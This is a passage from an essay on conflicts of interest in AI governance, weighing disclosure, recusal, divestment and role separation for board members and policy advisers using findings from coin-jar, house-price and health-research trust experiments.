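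Disclosure does less good in a boardroom. A director who announces a stake in a supplier still has the stake and can still vote on the contract. The other directors may be lenient with someone they like, as the economists in Barrios's study were with their own specialism. Recusal is the natural remedy because it removes the director's vote and, if the director also leaves the room, the chance to persuade the others.

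Recusal can deprive a decision-maker of useful advice. The coin-jar experiment cannot measure this loss because every estimator had an adviser, but a biased adviser who has held the jar might still be more useful than none. Similarly, an AI company's board may make a worse decision if its only safety researcher is recused. Recusal also fails when too many people have a conflict. If every OpenAI Foundation director who also sits on the company's board stepped aside whenever the two bodies' interests clashed, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would have to decide alone.

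The coin-jar figures support divestment most strongly. Advisers without a conflict exaggerated by 82 cents, and estimators earned more with them than with either kind of conflicted adviser. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Don Moore likewise said that "we really ought to look more at eliminating" conflicts instead of merely disclosing them. But the unconflicted advisers also earned money when estimators were right, in addition to having no stake in high estimates. Dan Hendrycks removed a possible reason for bias when he gave up his Gray Swan shares, but doing so did not give him a financial reward for accurate forecasts about AI law.

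Many affiliations in AI governance involve no asset that a person could sell. Helen Toner's conflict, for example, came from owing duties to two institutions. Resignation then takes the place of divestment, as when Jason Matheny left Anthropic's trust. A think tank that depends on one donor can look for more donors. Policymakers can also separate roles in advance, as US regulators did when they restricted accounting firms from selling consultancy to the companies they audited. An AI equivalent would bar a firm from evaluating a developer's models while selling that developer other services.

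The sensible order for a board member is therefore to give up financial stakes before taking the seat, step aside from decisions where another duty conflicts, and disclose any ties that remain. An outside policy adviser has no vote to give up, so an official taking the advice has to rely more on disclosure. Disclosure will work better if it names the company, the role and the dates, and if the official also consults someone without that tie.

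### From coins and drugs to AI policy

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied who paid for a piece of AI policy research, or whether a think tank disclosed an AI company's grant. In 2020, Hagendorff and Meding applied the work of Cain and colleagues to machine learning and warned that disclosure can increase trust in a biased expert. That may happen in other settings, but in the coin-jar experiment, disclosure moved people's estimates further from the advice, if it changed them at all.

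Three experiments from 2017 tested how affiliations affect trust in health research. Researchers told Americans that a study was run by a randomly chosen combination of partners, including companies, universities and government bodies. People distrusted the research when a company took part, even one with a good reputation, according to Lab Manager's *Public Skeptical of Research If Tied to a Company*. Surveys suggest that Americans trust AI researchers less than other scientists. They rated AI researchers 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.62 for climate scientists, as ScienceBlog reported. But a survey like this cannot show whether company money is the reason.

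The comparison between medicine and AI policy is weakest on the direction of the bias. A drug company wants its drug to work, and the coin-jar advisers wanted high estimates, so a careful reader could tell which way to adjust. The direction of an AI funder's bias is often hard to tell. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether tighter rules would help, and an AI company may oppose one safety law and support another. An official who learns that such a funder paid for a report may become more suspicious of it without knowing whether it is too strict or too lenient.

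People can check an estimate of a jar of coins or a house price against the true value, and later trials can show whether a drug works. But if legislators reject an AI safety bill and no disaster follows, they still won't know whether the bill was unnecessary or they were lucky. Without that feedback, it is much harder to learn how far to discount the advice of an expert with a stake in the outcome.

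In other ways, the experiments may overstate the danger. The coin-jar advisers were anonymous students who would never need an estimator's trust again, whereas a think-tank researcher who misleads a Senate office may lose access to it for years. Opponents also have a strong incentive to expose the mistake. The house-price advisers exaggerated even though they kept the same partner for four rounds, but four rounds are much shorter than a career in Washington.

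Doberstein's method would be easy to adapt to AI policy. Legislative staff could read the same memo on an AI bill under the name of a university, a think tank or an AI company, with a randomly chosen funding statement. If some versions named Coefficient Giving as the funder and others named OpenAI, the results would show whether philanthropic funding lowers their trust in the memo as much as company funding does.
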